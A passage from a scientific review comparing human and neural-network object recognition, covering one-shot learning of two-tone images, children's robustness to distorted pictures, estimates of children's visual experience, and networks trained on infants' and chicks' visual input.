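Brain recordings can help show where knowledge from a photograph affects recognition. In *Neural and Computational Mechanisms Underlying One-shot Perceptual Learning in Humans*, Hachisuka, Shor and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of evidence. They first changed the size, position or orientation of the pictures to find out what people store. Changing the size did not affect learning, but moving or rotating a picture reduced it, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where most of the researchers work. The results suggest that people store something closer to the visual pattern than just the idea of a dog, because rotation should matter little if they stored only the idea.

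The researchers then used brain scans to look for areas whose activity had the same properties. The only match was the high-level visual cortex, a late part of the visual system that responds to objects. They also recorded from electrodes implanted in patients' brains for medical reasons. The earliest changes linked to recognising the learned pictures appeared in the same area. Hachisuka and colleagues conclude that this area is the most likely place for this kind of learning.

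They also built a vision transformer with feedback, in which one module accumulates information from earlier pictures and another uses it to process the current one. After training on many images, the model could learn from a single view of an original much as people do. It reproduced and predicted people's behaviour, and the information it stored resembled activity in the high-level visual cortex. NYU Langone reports that it did better than leading models that lacked a comparable module.

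The model shows that stored pictures combined with feedback are enough to produce the effect. It doesn't show that the brain works the same way, or that no other design could produce the effect. The model also needed a lot of training before it could learn from one picture, so it is not an example of learning to see from little experience.

### Evidence from single neurons

Brain scans measure the combined activity of very many neurons and are too slow to follow a single act of recognition. *Single-neuron encoding of rapidly learned visual information reshapes human perception* (Armendariz, Blumberg and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 1,104 individual neurons in 13 patients with epilepsy. The patients saw each picture for half a second and pressed a button to say whether they recognised it. They reported recognising 4% of the two-tone images before seeing the original photographs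 and 83% afterwards, compared with 93% of the photographs themselves. On average, they needed fewer than two showings of a photograph to recognise its two-tone version. These figures rely on self-report, and patients who had just seen the photograph may have been too ready to answer yes.

To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify which of three photographs a patient was looking at from the activity of neurons in the occipital cortex, the visual area at the back of the brain. They tested it on activity from the two-tone versions, then also trained on the two-tone versions and tested on the photographs. Accuracy was 49% before learning and 62% afterwards, compared with 33% for guessing. The two-tone images were the same both times, so learning had made the brain's response to them more like its response to the photographs.

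This response also took longer to develop. Occipital activity 175 milliseconds after a photograph appeared was most similar to activity 300 milliseconds after its learned two-tone version appeared, a delay of 125 milliseconds. In the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory, the corresponding times were 325 and 425 milliseconds. Signals identifying the picture therefore appeared first in the occipital cortex, which suggests that they didn't depend on earlier signals from the memory areas. In support, Armendariz and colleagues cite a study in which patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe learned two-tone images about as well as healthy people.

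Eye movements probably don't explain the delay. A separate group of healthy participants kept their eyes still in about 83% of trials and moved them no more often for two-tone images than for photographs. The delay could reflect feedback from other parts of the cortex, perhaps including the high-level visual areas that Hachisuka and colleagues identified. But the electrode recordings don't show where the signals came from, and hard pictures might take longer to process with or without feedback. In a 2026 conference abstract on the same experiment, Armendariz says only that the occipital cortex "may not rely" on feedback from the medial temporal lobe.

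Experiments on monkeys separate early from late responses more directly. Rainer, Lee and Logothetis (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on the Function of Monkey Extrastriate Visual Cortex*, found that neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, carried more information about noisy pictures after monkeys had learned to identify them. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, recorded from V4 while monkeys practised finding camouflaged lines. Practice strengthened only the late part of the neurons' responses, which feedback influences. This is better evidence for feedback than a delay is, but the monkeys improved through practice rather than from seeing a single picture.

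### Giving a hint to a vision-language model

Unlike the networks in Milne and colleagues' study, many vision-language models can take a photograph and its two-tone version in the same prompt, but researchers have so far mostly tested them with hints in words. *Modeling the Effects of Language on Visual Perception with Deep Learning* (Gopal, Wood and colleagues, 2024) used two-tone images from an earlier experiment on people. When people saw a two-tone picture of cheese, 25% named it without help, 60% did so after the hint "foodstuff", and 95% chose correctly from a list of 15 categories.

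Gopal and colleagues tested 53 image networks and 22 versions of CLIP. Models that did better on ImageNet tended to do better on the two-tone images, but none matched people. InstructBLIP, an early vision-language model, exceeded human accuracy when given the same prompts as people. Its mistakes resembled people's about as closely as people's mistakes resembled one another's. However, a hint or a list can raise accuracy by ruling out wrong answers, even if the model extracts nothing more from the picture.

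Wording can also change a model's answers in unhelpful ways. Krútilová's *Faces from Fragments* reports a small pilot in which Gemini viewed new two-tone images of faces and eight of other objects. Gemini reported a face in two of the eight objects when asked directly whether there was one, but in only one when asked for a neutral description. The 20 human participants reported faces in 2.6% of cases when viewing non-face images.

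Hints can also change how models interpret pictures that have two valid readings. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, tested the LLaVA family of models on the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and on newly generated pictures that the models could not have memorised. Words and changes to the picture shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's, and the models usually gave only one interpretation at a time. But both readings of such a picture are already visible, whereas a two-tone image may be unrecognisable until the viewer has seen the original.

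None of these experiments gave a model the original photograph first, so they don't show whether current models can use it as adults do. In the common design, the image network would process the two pictures separately, and the language model would have to relate them. Asking for a name would be a poor test, because the model could name the object from the photograph alone. Asking it to point to the hat would be better, but it could copy the hat's position from the photograph unless the experimenter moved or resized the two-tone image. Some trials should also use a photograph of a different cowboy in another pose, which would supply the same name but a different outline. Any extra benefit from the matching photograph would then have to come from its visual details.

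## How much visual experience recognition needs

The models that rival people at recognizing objects in distorted pictures have trained on between 14 million and several billion photographs. People's robustness might also come from extensive visual experience, since they spend years looking at objects in rain, shadow and poor light. If so, young children should do much worse than adults on distorted pictures and improve steadily as they see more. If young children are already robust, either they learn more from each view than the models do, or their visual system starts out with something the models lack.

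### Children and distorted pictures

Huber and colleagues tested 146 children and teenagers aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, in 23,474 trials. They presented the test to the children as a game. One group saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise. A second saw pictures with eidolon distortions, which shift small parts of a picture until it looks smeared. A third saw the cue-conflict pictures used to measure shape bias.

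The table gives percent accuracy for four of the five age groups and three of the five networks. Chance accuracy is 6.25%. Moderate noise affects 20% of the pixels, and strong noise affects 35%.

| Observer | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise | No smearing | Moderate smearing | Strong smearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 30.6 | 77.2 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| Ages 7–9 | 90.7 | 66.1 | 45.4 | 91.5 | 69.9 | 42.9 |
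| Ages 13–15 | 94.4 | 73.4 | 50.9 | 96.2 | 79.3 | 52.9 |
| Adults | 95.8 | 71.7 | 52.9 | 98.8 | 88.3 | 54.6 |
| ResNeXt (1.3 million images) | 98.8 | 28.8 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 26.3 |
| BiT-M (14 million) | 98.8 | 78.8 | 58.8 | 100 | 50.0 | 17.5 |
| SWAG (3.6 billion) | 100 | 96.3 | 76.3 | 100 | 68.8 | 22.5 |

The youngest children made many mistakes even on clean pictures, but mostly in certain categories. They recognised airplanes nearly as well as adults did, but only 36% of the clocks, while adults recognised 97%. Huber and colleagues conclude that young children know fewer categories but recognise the ones they know in much the same way as adults. The researchers therefore also measured robustness as the share of each group's accuracy on clean pictures that remained when the pictures were distorted.

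By that measure, the researchers call 4- to 6-year-olds essentially adult-like, which slightly overstates the result. The youngest kept 82% of their clean accuracy under moderate noise, more than the adults' 75%. But they kept only 43% under strong noise and 38% under strong smearing, while adults kept 55% in both cases. The measure also makes weak observers look better than they are, as Huber and colleagues point out, because someone who guessed at random on every picture would keep 100%. Milne and colleagues cite earlier research in which recognition amid clutter, noise or unusual lighting did not become adult-like until at least age 10. The two accounts are compatible, since accuracy in Huber and colleagues' study also kept rising through childhood.

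The contrast with ResNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, is clearer. ResNeXt beat the youngest children by almost 30 percentage points on clean pictures but fell to about chance under strong noise, where the children still got 31% right. The children led by only a few points on smeared pictures, which means little because each network score is based on 80 pictures.

Children also seem to approach the task the way adults do. Their shape bias was 0.88 at ages 4 to 6 and between 0.91 and 0.94 in the older groups, compared with 0.97 for adults. None of the five networks scored above 0.57. Children tend to fail on the same noisy pictures as adults, while the networks tend to fail on others. Error consistency on these pictures averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and networks.

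### Counting the images a child has seen

Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot and take in most of their information. For a five-year-old, a simple version of the calculation goes like this:

1. Five years at 12 waking hours a day is 5 × 365 × 12 × 3,600, or about 79 million seconds.
2. Children of this age rest their eyes on one spot for about 390 milliseconds when looking at pictures. That makes 2.56 fixations a second, or about 202 million in five years.
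3. Successive fixations often land on the same toy in the same room, so the researcher has to decide how often a fixation counts as a new image.

The third step matters far more than the other two. The table compares each choice with the 14 million images in BiT-M's training set. BiT-M is a useful comparison because it averaged 51% accuracy on moderately and strongly distorted pictures, between the 4- to 6-year-olds (43%) and the 7- to 9-year-olds (56%).

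| A new image every | Images seen by age five | Compared with BiT-M's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | 202 million | 14 times as many |
| Second | 79 million | 6 times as many |
| Eight seconds | 9.9 million | About 30% fewer |
| Minute | 1.3 million | About 90% fewer |

Depending on how images are counted, the same child can have seen 14 times as many as the network or a tenth as many. At one image a minute, a five-year-old has seen about as many images as ImageNet contains.

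Huber and colleagues give somewhat higher figures for a five-year-old, with 99.4 million waking seconds and 254 million fixations, and consider 10.6 to 84.8 million images most likely. Their waking time works out at nearly 15 hours a day from birth, although they put the average for the first year at 11.5. They describe their minimum of 4.2 million as one image a minute, but it is the number of fixations divided by 60, or one image about every 23 seconds. Neither error matters much, because the choice of rate alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 100.

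A network's images can also be counted with or without repeats. BiT-M trained on 14 million photographs and saw each one 30 times, for a total of 420 million images. Huber and colleagues suggest comparing the higher human estimates with this larger total, because a child who sees the same kitchen every day also gets repeats. On that comparison, a five-year-old has had about half as much input as BiT-M. The child has had more if every waking second counts as a distinct picture but only distinct photographs count for the network. The evidence that children need less data than BiT-M therefore depends on how one counts images.

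SWAG averaged 66% accuracy on the moderately and strongly distorted pictures, about the same as 13- to 15-year-olds, who averaged 64%. Huber and colleagues estimate that the teenagers had made at most 779 million fixations, while SWAG had processed 7.2 billion images, about nine times as many. Even if each of SWAG's 3.6 billion photographs is counted only once, it had processed almost five times as many images as the teenagers had made fixations. If the teenagers fixated at a slower rate than the estimate assumes, the gap would be wider.

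SWAG's average also obscures two very different results. It was far better than the teenagers on noise and far worse on smeared pictures, called eidolons. Under strong smearing, it got 22.5% right and they got 52.9%. SWAG was trained on billions of photographs, but they probably included no eidolons. Huber and colleagues note that large collections are much less likely to contain eidolons, which vision researchers invented, than common distortions such as blur.

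The study's five networks are now dated. They come from 2014 to 2022, and none is a vision transformer, a type of model that tends to be more robust. SWAG's training took nine times as many images as a teenager has made fixations, but a better design or training method might need far fewer.

Comparing age groups provides a second line of evidence that doesn't depend on comparing people with machines. From ages 7–9 to adulthood, the estimated number of fixations grows fivefold, from 405 million to 2 billion, but average accuracy on the distorted pictures rises only from 56% to 67%. Additional visual experience therefore improves accuracy little once a child has reached school age. Children might still need a great deal of it before then, and the study can't rule this out because its youngest participants had already had four years of visual experience. Huber and colleagues also suggest that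 people may create extra practice by recombining memories in imagination and dreams, which the fixation count doesn't include.

### Preschoolers and masked outlines

Vladislav Ayzenberg and Stella Lourenco gave even younger children a test designed for adults. In the conference version of their study, *Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (2024), they tested 128 children aged 3 to 5 on outline drawings. Some outlines were complete, some had disturbed contours and some had gaps. Each appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds with a mask before and after it, and the child chose between two objects.

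Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance with every kind of outline at every speed. Three-year-olds did better than chance at every speed with complete outlines, but only at 200 milliseconds with disturbed contours and only at 250 milliseconds with gaps. Doing better than chance on a two-way choice is fairly easy, but the networks often beat chance by less than the children did.

Ayzenberg and Lourenco tested two groups of networks. The first contained versions of VOneNet, a convolutional network whose first stage imitates the brain's primary visual cortex, some with recurrent (feedback) connections and some without. The second contained a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, both built for high accuracy. For each pair of objects, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's responses to between 5 and 300 photographs and tested it on the outlines.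 They tried six kinds of classifier and kept the best result, which favours the networks.

Even so, the networks mostly matched just the youngest children, and only at the fastest speeds or on outlines with gaps. They rarely matched the 4- and 5-year-olds. A recurrent VOneNet trained on 1.5 million pictures did at least as well as ConvNeXt, which was trained on 14 million, so a larger training set did not by itself improve recognition of outlines. Training on restyled pictures, which vary more in texture, helped.

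The journal version, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (*Science Advances*, July 2025), reports that some models matched the children, but only after receiving more examples of objects than a child could ever experience. Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025) likewise says that the only models that performed better had more visual experience than a human can have.

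How much visual experience a human "can have" again depends on how one counts. A training set of 400 million images is twice the number of fixations a five-year-old has made, but 300 times the number of images the child has seen if we count one a minute. The university's announcement also describes the children as outperforming the best computer vision models available. That is a broader claim than the conference results support, because the vision transformer and ConvNeXt tested there date from 2020 and 2022. Neither the announcement nor the conference results show how the vision-language models of 2026 would do. Outlines may not have been new to the children either, since many will have seen drawings in picture books.

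### Training models on children's own video

A more direct way to match experience is to train a model on what a child sees. SAYCam, a collection of head-camera video from three children known as S, A and Y, made this possible. The children wore the camera for an hour or two a week from about six months to two and a half years of age.

Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child’s perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on this video without labels. Their best method makes two altered copies of a frame by cropping it and changing its colours, then adjusts the network until it responds to both copies in the same way. They then froze the network and trained one new layer on the labels of each of nine tests, including ImageNet, a set of distorted ImageNet pictures and two tests of outlining objects.

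On average, the network trained on 194 hours from child S reached 69.7% of the score of the same design trained on all of ImageNet, as did a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet. The networks for A and Y reached 66.5% and 64.5%, and an untrained network with random weights reached 18.6%. The children's networks did surprisingly well given that the 472 hours from all three children amount to about 40 days of experience, at 12 waking hours a day.

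These results don't establish that a few weeks of a child's view are nearly enough, for two reasons. The new layer learned from labelled photographs, more than a million for ImageNet, which toddlers don't get. And the last 30% may require far more video than the first 70%. Combining all three children's video more than doubled the amount but raised the score only from 69.7% to 70.2%. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier study by Orhan, which estimated that networks of the time would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match people at recognising objects. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but the small gain from adding two more children's video also suggests that matching people would take much more experience.

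The networks trained on children's video also depended more on the background than those trained on ImageNet. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports a related weakness in a vision-language model that was trained on SAYCam and did very poorly on video from 923 other people. The paper suggests that the model had learned to recognise gloves partly by their position at the end of an arm, and could not use that clue when they appeared elsewhere.

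Children also have to learn what things are called. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024) describes a model trained like CLIP, but on frames from 61 hours of S's video paired with the words spoken at that moment, instead of photographs paired with captions. Given a word and four frames, the model picked the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. For half of the 22 words tested, it came within 5% of CLIP's accuracy, though CLIP had trained on 400 million captioned images. But the test frames also came from S's video, so they showed much the same rooms and belongings as the training frames.

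Results on new pictures are much weaker. *EgoBabyVLM*, a benchmark paper by Lin, Rust and colleagues (May 2026), trained two kinds of model on BabyView, which contains 863 hours of video from 31 children. One learned by matching images to words, as CLIP does, and the other by writing captions. The researchers tested both on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, using words from the models' training data. Guessing would score 50%. They repeated the training with similar amounts of other material.

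| Training material | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head-camera video | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adults' head-camera video | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5 | 61.9 |

The models trained on children's video learned almost nothing that the test could detect, and those trained on adults' video did no better. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the loose connection between what people say and what the camera shows. For example, a parent may talk about lunch while the child looks at a shoe. To test this explanation, they shuffled the captions of the photographs. When every caption was mismatched, the matching model's score fell to 48.8%, which confirms that it needs some correct pairs.

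With three quarters of the captions shuffled, however, the model still scored 61.2%, well above the score for children's video. A minority of accurate captions was therefore enough for this model, and children's video seems to offer fewer clear examples, or harder ones. Motion blur, clutter and half-visible objects could all contribute. The scores also depend on words as well as pictures, so they don't show that the networks failed to recognise objects by sight, just as a child can tell a whisk from a spoon without knowing the word "whisk".

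### What infants may start with

If children need less visual experience than the networks do, they may begin with useful structure. Evolution has shaped animal vision over hundreds of millions of years, and a count of fixations doesn't include that history. Developmental psychologists have proposed several kinds of inborn structure, including a tendency to divide a scene into objects.

Orhan and Lake's results count against the strong form of this idea. Their networks had no built-in knowledge of objects, yet they grouped pictures into dogs, birds, vehicles and food without labels, and could roughly locate things in a scene. Orhan and Lake conclude that this knowledge may be unnecessary for these abilities, but they leave open whether a network without it could reach human level with a realistic amount of experience. Still, building in a preference for objects seems to help. In *Objects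 Before Words* (2026), this preference improved word learning from S's video, with consistent but modest gains on out-of-distribution pictures.

Infants show signs of object knowledge within their first year. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2022), in *Perception of an object’s global shape is best described by a model*, report that 6- to 12-month-olds who had grown used to a single unfamiliar object could group other new objects with it, even when the parts differed. Of the models compared, one that describes an object by its internal skeleton, like a stick figure, best fitted the infants' behaviour.

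Brain scans show signs of visual categories at an even younger age. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 awake two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from 12 categories, such as animals and household objects, and obtained usable data from 101. For each pair of pictures, they measured how similar the brain's responses were. They then checked whether pictures from the same category produced more similar responses than pictures from different ones, after allowing for size, colour, elongation and compactness.

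In two-month-old infants, the pattern of similarities in the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognise objects, correlated with the adult pattern at 0.58. The division between animate and inanimate things was present but faint, with a correlation of 0.20, which rose to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Another object-sensitive region, on the side of the brain, was very immature at two months, with a correlation to adults of 0.12.

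By two months, infants have had time to learn something from what they see. At about 11.5 waking hours a day, a two-month-old has been awake for some 690 hours, more than three times the length of the video from which Orhan and Lake's network learned its categories. However, infants see much less sharply than a camera, and nobody knows whether they learn as efficiently as a network. O'Doherty and colleagues also found that the infants' patterns resembled those in a deep network, and inferred that the features behind them can be learned from visual input. That shows learning is possible, but not that infants acquired the categories this way, because evolution could have produced similar features.

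To separate the two explanations, researchers must control everything an animal sees from birth, which is possible with chicks. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, newborn chicks spent their first week in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. The chicks could develop object recognition from experience with that single object, but those raised with an object that had surface features later recognised objects better than those raised with a line drawing.

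## How the kind of visual experience matters

A learner gets different information from a thousand images of one cup than from one image each of a thousand cups. The images of one cup show how its appearance changes when the viewer moves, the light fades or a hand covers the rim. The images of a thousand cups show how much cups differ from one another. To recognise a new cup from a new angle, a learner has to allow for both kinds of variation. If what it learns from one cup's changing appearance carries over to other cups, seeing a few objects many times could be as useful as seeing a much larger collection.

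### A few familiar objects

In the 1980s, the psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of the objects her one-year-old son saw and the names he heard. Most of his experience with things the family called ducks came from three objects: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Mervis worried that he couldn't form a general idea of a duck from so few examples. Yet later experiments found that infants aged 6 to 12 months tend to look at the right picture when they hear a common name, even if they have never seen the particular object pictured.

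Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, measured how narrow infants' experience usually is. They took one image every five seconds from head-camera video of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. Coders identified each individual bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window in the 11,549 images. On average, the object an infant saw most often accounted for 48% of its category's appearances, and the top three accounted for 78%. The top object's share ranged from 29% for chairs to 75% for tables.

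The images of that one object varied widely. The researchers compared images by their mix of colours. Two images of the same cup could be almost alike or very different, depending on where the cup was, such as on the table or in the dishwasher. When the researchers linked the most similar tenth of image pairs, the images formed dense clusters with some links between them, a pattern they call "lumpy". 20% of the images had no link to any other, compared with 50% after they shuffled the labels for infant and category. Part of this difference may come from the rooms in the background, because the researchers compared whole images and the shuffling mixed images from different homes.

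They then tested whether lumpy training sets help networks recognise new objects. They trained two ResNets, with 18 and 50 layers, and a small vision transformer from scratch on six categories at a time. For each kind of picture, they made two training sets of the same size:

- **Rendered objects (3,600 images):** Both sets showed six objects per category from random angles. In the uniform set, each object supplied a sixth of its category's images. In the skewed set, one object supplied 35%.
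- **Animal faces (1,500 images):** The uniform set had one photograph each of 250 animals per category. The skewed set had about 190 animals per category, with extra photographs of one of them, including mirror images.

All three networks were more accurate on new objects and animals when trained on the skewed sets, for both kinds of picture. The advantage averaged 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 4.8). A ResNet-50 trained on the uniform set of rendered objects got about 57% right, compared with 17% for guessing. The gain is small, but researchers generally expect uniform sampling to work better, and the gain held for faces even though the skewed set had fewer animals.

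The lumpy structure may not explain the gain. Only the skewed set of faces contained mirror images, which often improve training by themselves. Its images were also less connected than those in the uniform set by two of the four similarity measures. The rendered objects are cleaner evidence because neither of their sets had mirror images.

The experiment doesn't yet explain how infants generalise. The networks received a correct label with every picture, while infants hear names only occasionally. Nobody has shown infants different mixes of objects and then tested how well they recognise new ones. Ramirez and colleagues regard such a test as the next step. It is also unclear whether experience outside mealtimes, or in other cultures, has the same structure.

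### Views that follow one another

Even without labels, an infant can learn from the fact that two views a moment apart usually show the same things. Researchers train networks on this principle by rewarding similar vectors for neighbouring video frames. For a frame with vector **a** and a neighbour with vector **b**, a common measure of error is

L = −log [ exp(*s*(**a**, **b**)/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*(**a**, **k**)/τ) ]

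Here *s* is the similarity of two vectors, the sum covers **b** and a set of other frames, and the constant τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the similarity is 0.9 for the neighbour and 0.5 for each of 100 other frames. The fraction in brackets is then 0.35. If training lowers the similarity to the other frames to 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.92 and the error falls. The network can reduce the error by discarding what changes from one moment to the next, such as the angle of the cup, and keeping what stays the same.

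The kitchen behind a cup may also stay the same from one moment to the next, just as the cup does. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, which makes the background less of a problem. In *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025) imitated this with about 3,600 hours of head-camera video, mostly by predicting where the wearer was looking and cropping each frame around that point.

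Training on cropped frames instead of whole ones raised accuracy on ImageNet from 49.0% to 50.6%. On five tests of finer distinctions, such as breeds of pet and models of car, average accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.9%. With medium-sized crops, the network also relied less on the background. But it did slightly worse on two easy tests with ten categories each, and it got steadily worse at recognising places as the crops got smaller.

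### From blur to sharpness and from grey to colour

Newborns see a blurry world with little colour, and their vision sharpens over the first year. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks in similar stages to find out whether these early limits are useful. The first 30 rounds of training combine three elements:

1. **Colour:** Each image is a mixture, *s* × (colour version) + (1 − *s*) × (grey version). Over five stages, *s* rises from between 0.20 and 0.36 to between 0.84 and 1.
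2. **Sharpness:** A blur filter with a width of 4 pixels, on images 224 pixels wide, shrinks to nothing in five steps.
3. **Continuity:** Training rewards similar vectors for neighbouring frames throughout.

The full method adds 70 rounds with ordinary images, still with the reward for neighbouring frames.

The researchers first tested the early stages alone, using videos that circle objects from ten categories. They measured errors on distorted pictures as a percentage of AlexNet's errors, so lower is better. A ResNet scored 84.8 with the colour stages in their natural order, 87.3 with the same stages mixed at random, 94.1 with the order reversed, and 90.8 with full colour throughout. Combining colour, sharpness and continuity lowered the score to 72.0. The test included blurred pictures, so practice with blur may explain some of this gain, but not all of it, because a shuffled version with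 the same blur did worse.

For the full method, Cai and colleagues also used about 35,000 frames from child S in the SAYCam collection. They used ten test datasets in all: ordinary and distorted versions of the object videos, the child's video and ImageNet photographs, plus cue-conflict pictures, silhouettes and two tests of depth. They trained a ResNet and a vision transformer with each of two training methods, for a total of four networks.

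Staged training beat standard training for all four networks on new frames from the child's video, by 0.5 to 8.1 percentage points. It also lowered the error score on distorted frames by 3.6 to 11.4, and raised accuracy by 2.8 to 8.1 points when the networks judged whether an arrow or a ball was closer.

Other results were mixed. On undistorted ImageNet photographs, two of the networks did slightly better with staged training and two slightly worse. On silhouettes, which were tested with only three categories, one network rose from 51.1% to 62.2% while another fell from 54.4% to 41.1%. Shape bias ranged from 19% to 45%, so the networks still followed texture more often than shape. One network trained on videos of 50 kinds of object reached 85.0% accuracy with standard training and 80.1% with staged training.

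The second depth test imitates an experiment in which infants hesitate to crawl over a glass-covered drop. The staged network answered correctly for all three pictures, but random guessing between the two answers would do so one time in eight. This result is not enough to show that the network perceives depth as an infant does.

Standard training also lacked the reward for neighbouring frames, so comparing it with the full method doesn't isolate the effect of blur and colour. Shuffling the stages is a better control. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits videos of one large object in the centre, and that its value for cluttered everyday video is uncertain. Some evidence from people supports the idea behind it, however. In a study they cite, children who first gained clear sight through cataract surgery, when their colour vision was already mature, recognised grey pictures much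 less well than coloured ones.

### One object in a virtual chamber

In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) controlled everything that newborn chicks saw and found that the chicks could recognise an object from new viewpoints after seeing only three images of it, 15 degrees apart. But more viewpoints don't make up for every gap in experience. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks failed to recognise line drawings whether the object they grew up with moved through 60 degrees or turned through a full circle.

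Some researchers take such rapid learning as a sign that chicks are born with a sense of shape. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested whether a network could learn one from the same sparse surroundings. They built a virtual copy of a chick's chamber, which contained one rotating object with a different shape and colour on each side. A simulated animal moved around, turned its head and recorded 80,000 images. The team then trained vision transformers of four sizes to produce similar vectors for images close together in time.

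To test the networks, they used 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours. They checked whether a network's vectors were more alike for objects of the same shape or for objects of the same colour. Before training, colour mattered most. After training on the single object, shape mattered most in all but the smallest transformer. The researchers then changed the simulated experience:

- **Shuffled images:** With the same images in random order, none of the transformers learned to group objects by shape.
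- **No head movements:** When the animal moved but always faced the object directly, they learned this only partly, if at all.
- **No views along the way:** When the animal jumped between 49 places, the transformers again became only partly sensitive to shape.
- **One direction of movement:** When it could change its position only sideways, or only nearer and further, most of them failed. One medium-sized transformer succeeded in 4 of 10 repeated runs with sideways positions only, compared with 9 of 10 when the animal could explore freely.

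Convolutional networks learned to group objects by shape under all these conditions except when the images were shuffled. Their built-in assumptions about space apparently made up for missing viewpoints but not for missing continuity.

The transformers, too, needed more than continuous views to favour shape. The researchers also altered the training images at random, as developers often do. In separate tests with adults' head-camera video, the transformers favoured shape only when these alterations changed or removed colour. Blurring, cropping and mirroring didn't help. Part of the switch from colour to shape therefore came from the random colour changes, which make colour a poor clue to which images belong together.

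Pandey and colleagues got the same effect when they replaced the random changes with a more natural filter, a simple artificial retina that preserved colour only near the centre of the image. Three of the four transformers then learned to favour shape, provided the coloured area was as small as the colour-rich centre of human vision. This shows that a network can learn to group objects by shape from a single object, which weakens the argument that chicks must be born with this ability. The test only compared shape with colour, though, so it doesn't show whether the networks would also prefer shape to texture or could name everyday objects.

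### Three-dimensional shape from several viewpoints

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested people's grasp of three-dimensional shape without asking them to name anything. Each question in its benchmark, MOCHI, has two pictures of the same object from different viewpoints and a third picture of a different object. The observer picks the odd one out or, in some experiments, matches two pictures of the same object.

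MOCHI has more than 2,000 such sets of pictures. They include photographs of everyday objects, grey objects on unrelated backgrounds, household objects without surface texture, and abstract shapes made by a program. More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials. To compare tasks with different odds of guessing correctly, the researchers rescaled accuracy as

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

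People scored 78% on average, on a scale where guessing among three pictures scores 0%. This corresponds to about 85% correct answers. The best standard model, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%, even with a small classifier trained on similar questions. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on photographs without labels. The smallest version in the study, which has about one-thirteenth as many weights as the largest, scored 32%. People outperform the models only when they have enough time. With less than 100 milliseconds per picture, they do about as well as the models, much as they do with objects in unusual poses.

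Standard models like DINOv2 process each photograph separately. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) studies models trained on sets of photographs that show the same scene from different positions. One of these models, VGGT, predicts the camera's position for each photograph and the distance to each visible point, without hand-coded rules of geometry.

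VGGT also produces a confidence, *c*, for its depth estimate at each pixel. If we leave out a term that compares neighbouring pixels, training minimises the sum over all pixels of

*c* × *e* − α log *c*

where *e* is the error in the estimated depth and α is a constant. The first term makes errors more costly when confidence is high, and the second rewards confidence. For a given error, the total is lowest when *c* = α/*e*. Training therefore pushes the network towards high confidence where it can expect small errors.

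The researchers used this confidence to answer MOCHI's questions without training VGGT on the task. They gave it the pictures in pairs. Confidence tends to be higher for two views of the same object, because they have more points in common than views of different objects. The researchers therefore chose the picture whose pairs had the lowest average confidence as the odd one out.

VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The human data came from about 350 people, according to a 2026 conference abstract by Bonnen and colleagues. The version of DINOv2 that serves as VGGT's first stage scored 28.5% without task training. It is smaller than the version that had scored 44%.

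Questions that were hard for people tended to be hard for VGGT too. Average human accuracy rose from 63.0% on the questions where VGGT's answer was least clear to 92.5% where it was clearest. People also took longer on questions where VGGT needed more layers to settle on the right answer. This correlation was 0.80 when trials were averaged in groups, but only 0.16 after the researchers controlled for VGGT's confidence. They acknowledge that the correlation may reflect how hard the questions are, rather than any similarity in how people and VGGT solve them.

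It is unclear how much of VGGT's success comes from its training on several viewpoints. VGGT processes two pictures together, while DINOv2 processes them separately, and this alone could make matching easier. Training on several viewpoints is also not enough by itself, since three other models trained this way did not reach the human score. VGGT was also trained to predict exact depth and camera positions, whereas children get only rough equivalents from having two eyes and feeling their own movements.

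### When more variety helps

The experiments change different aspects of visual experience, and some change more than one at a time.

| Change | What stays the same | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| More images of one object | Number of images and categories | For animal faces, the number of animals and the use of mirror images |
| Blur and grey first, compared with random order | The kinds of image used in the early stages | Little, when only the early stages are tested |
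| Continuous video, compared with shuffled images | The images themselves | Nothing |
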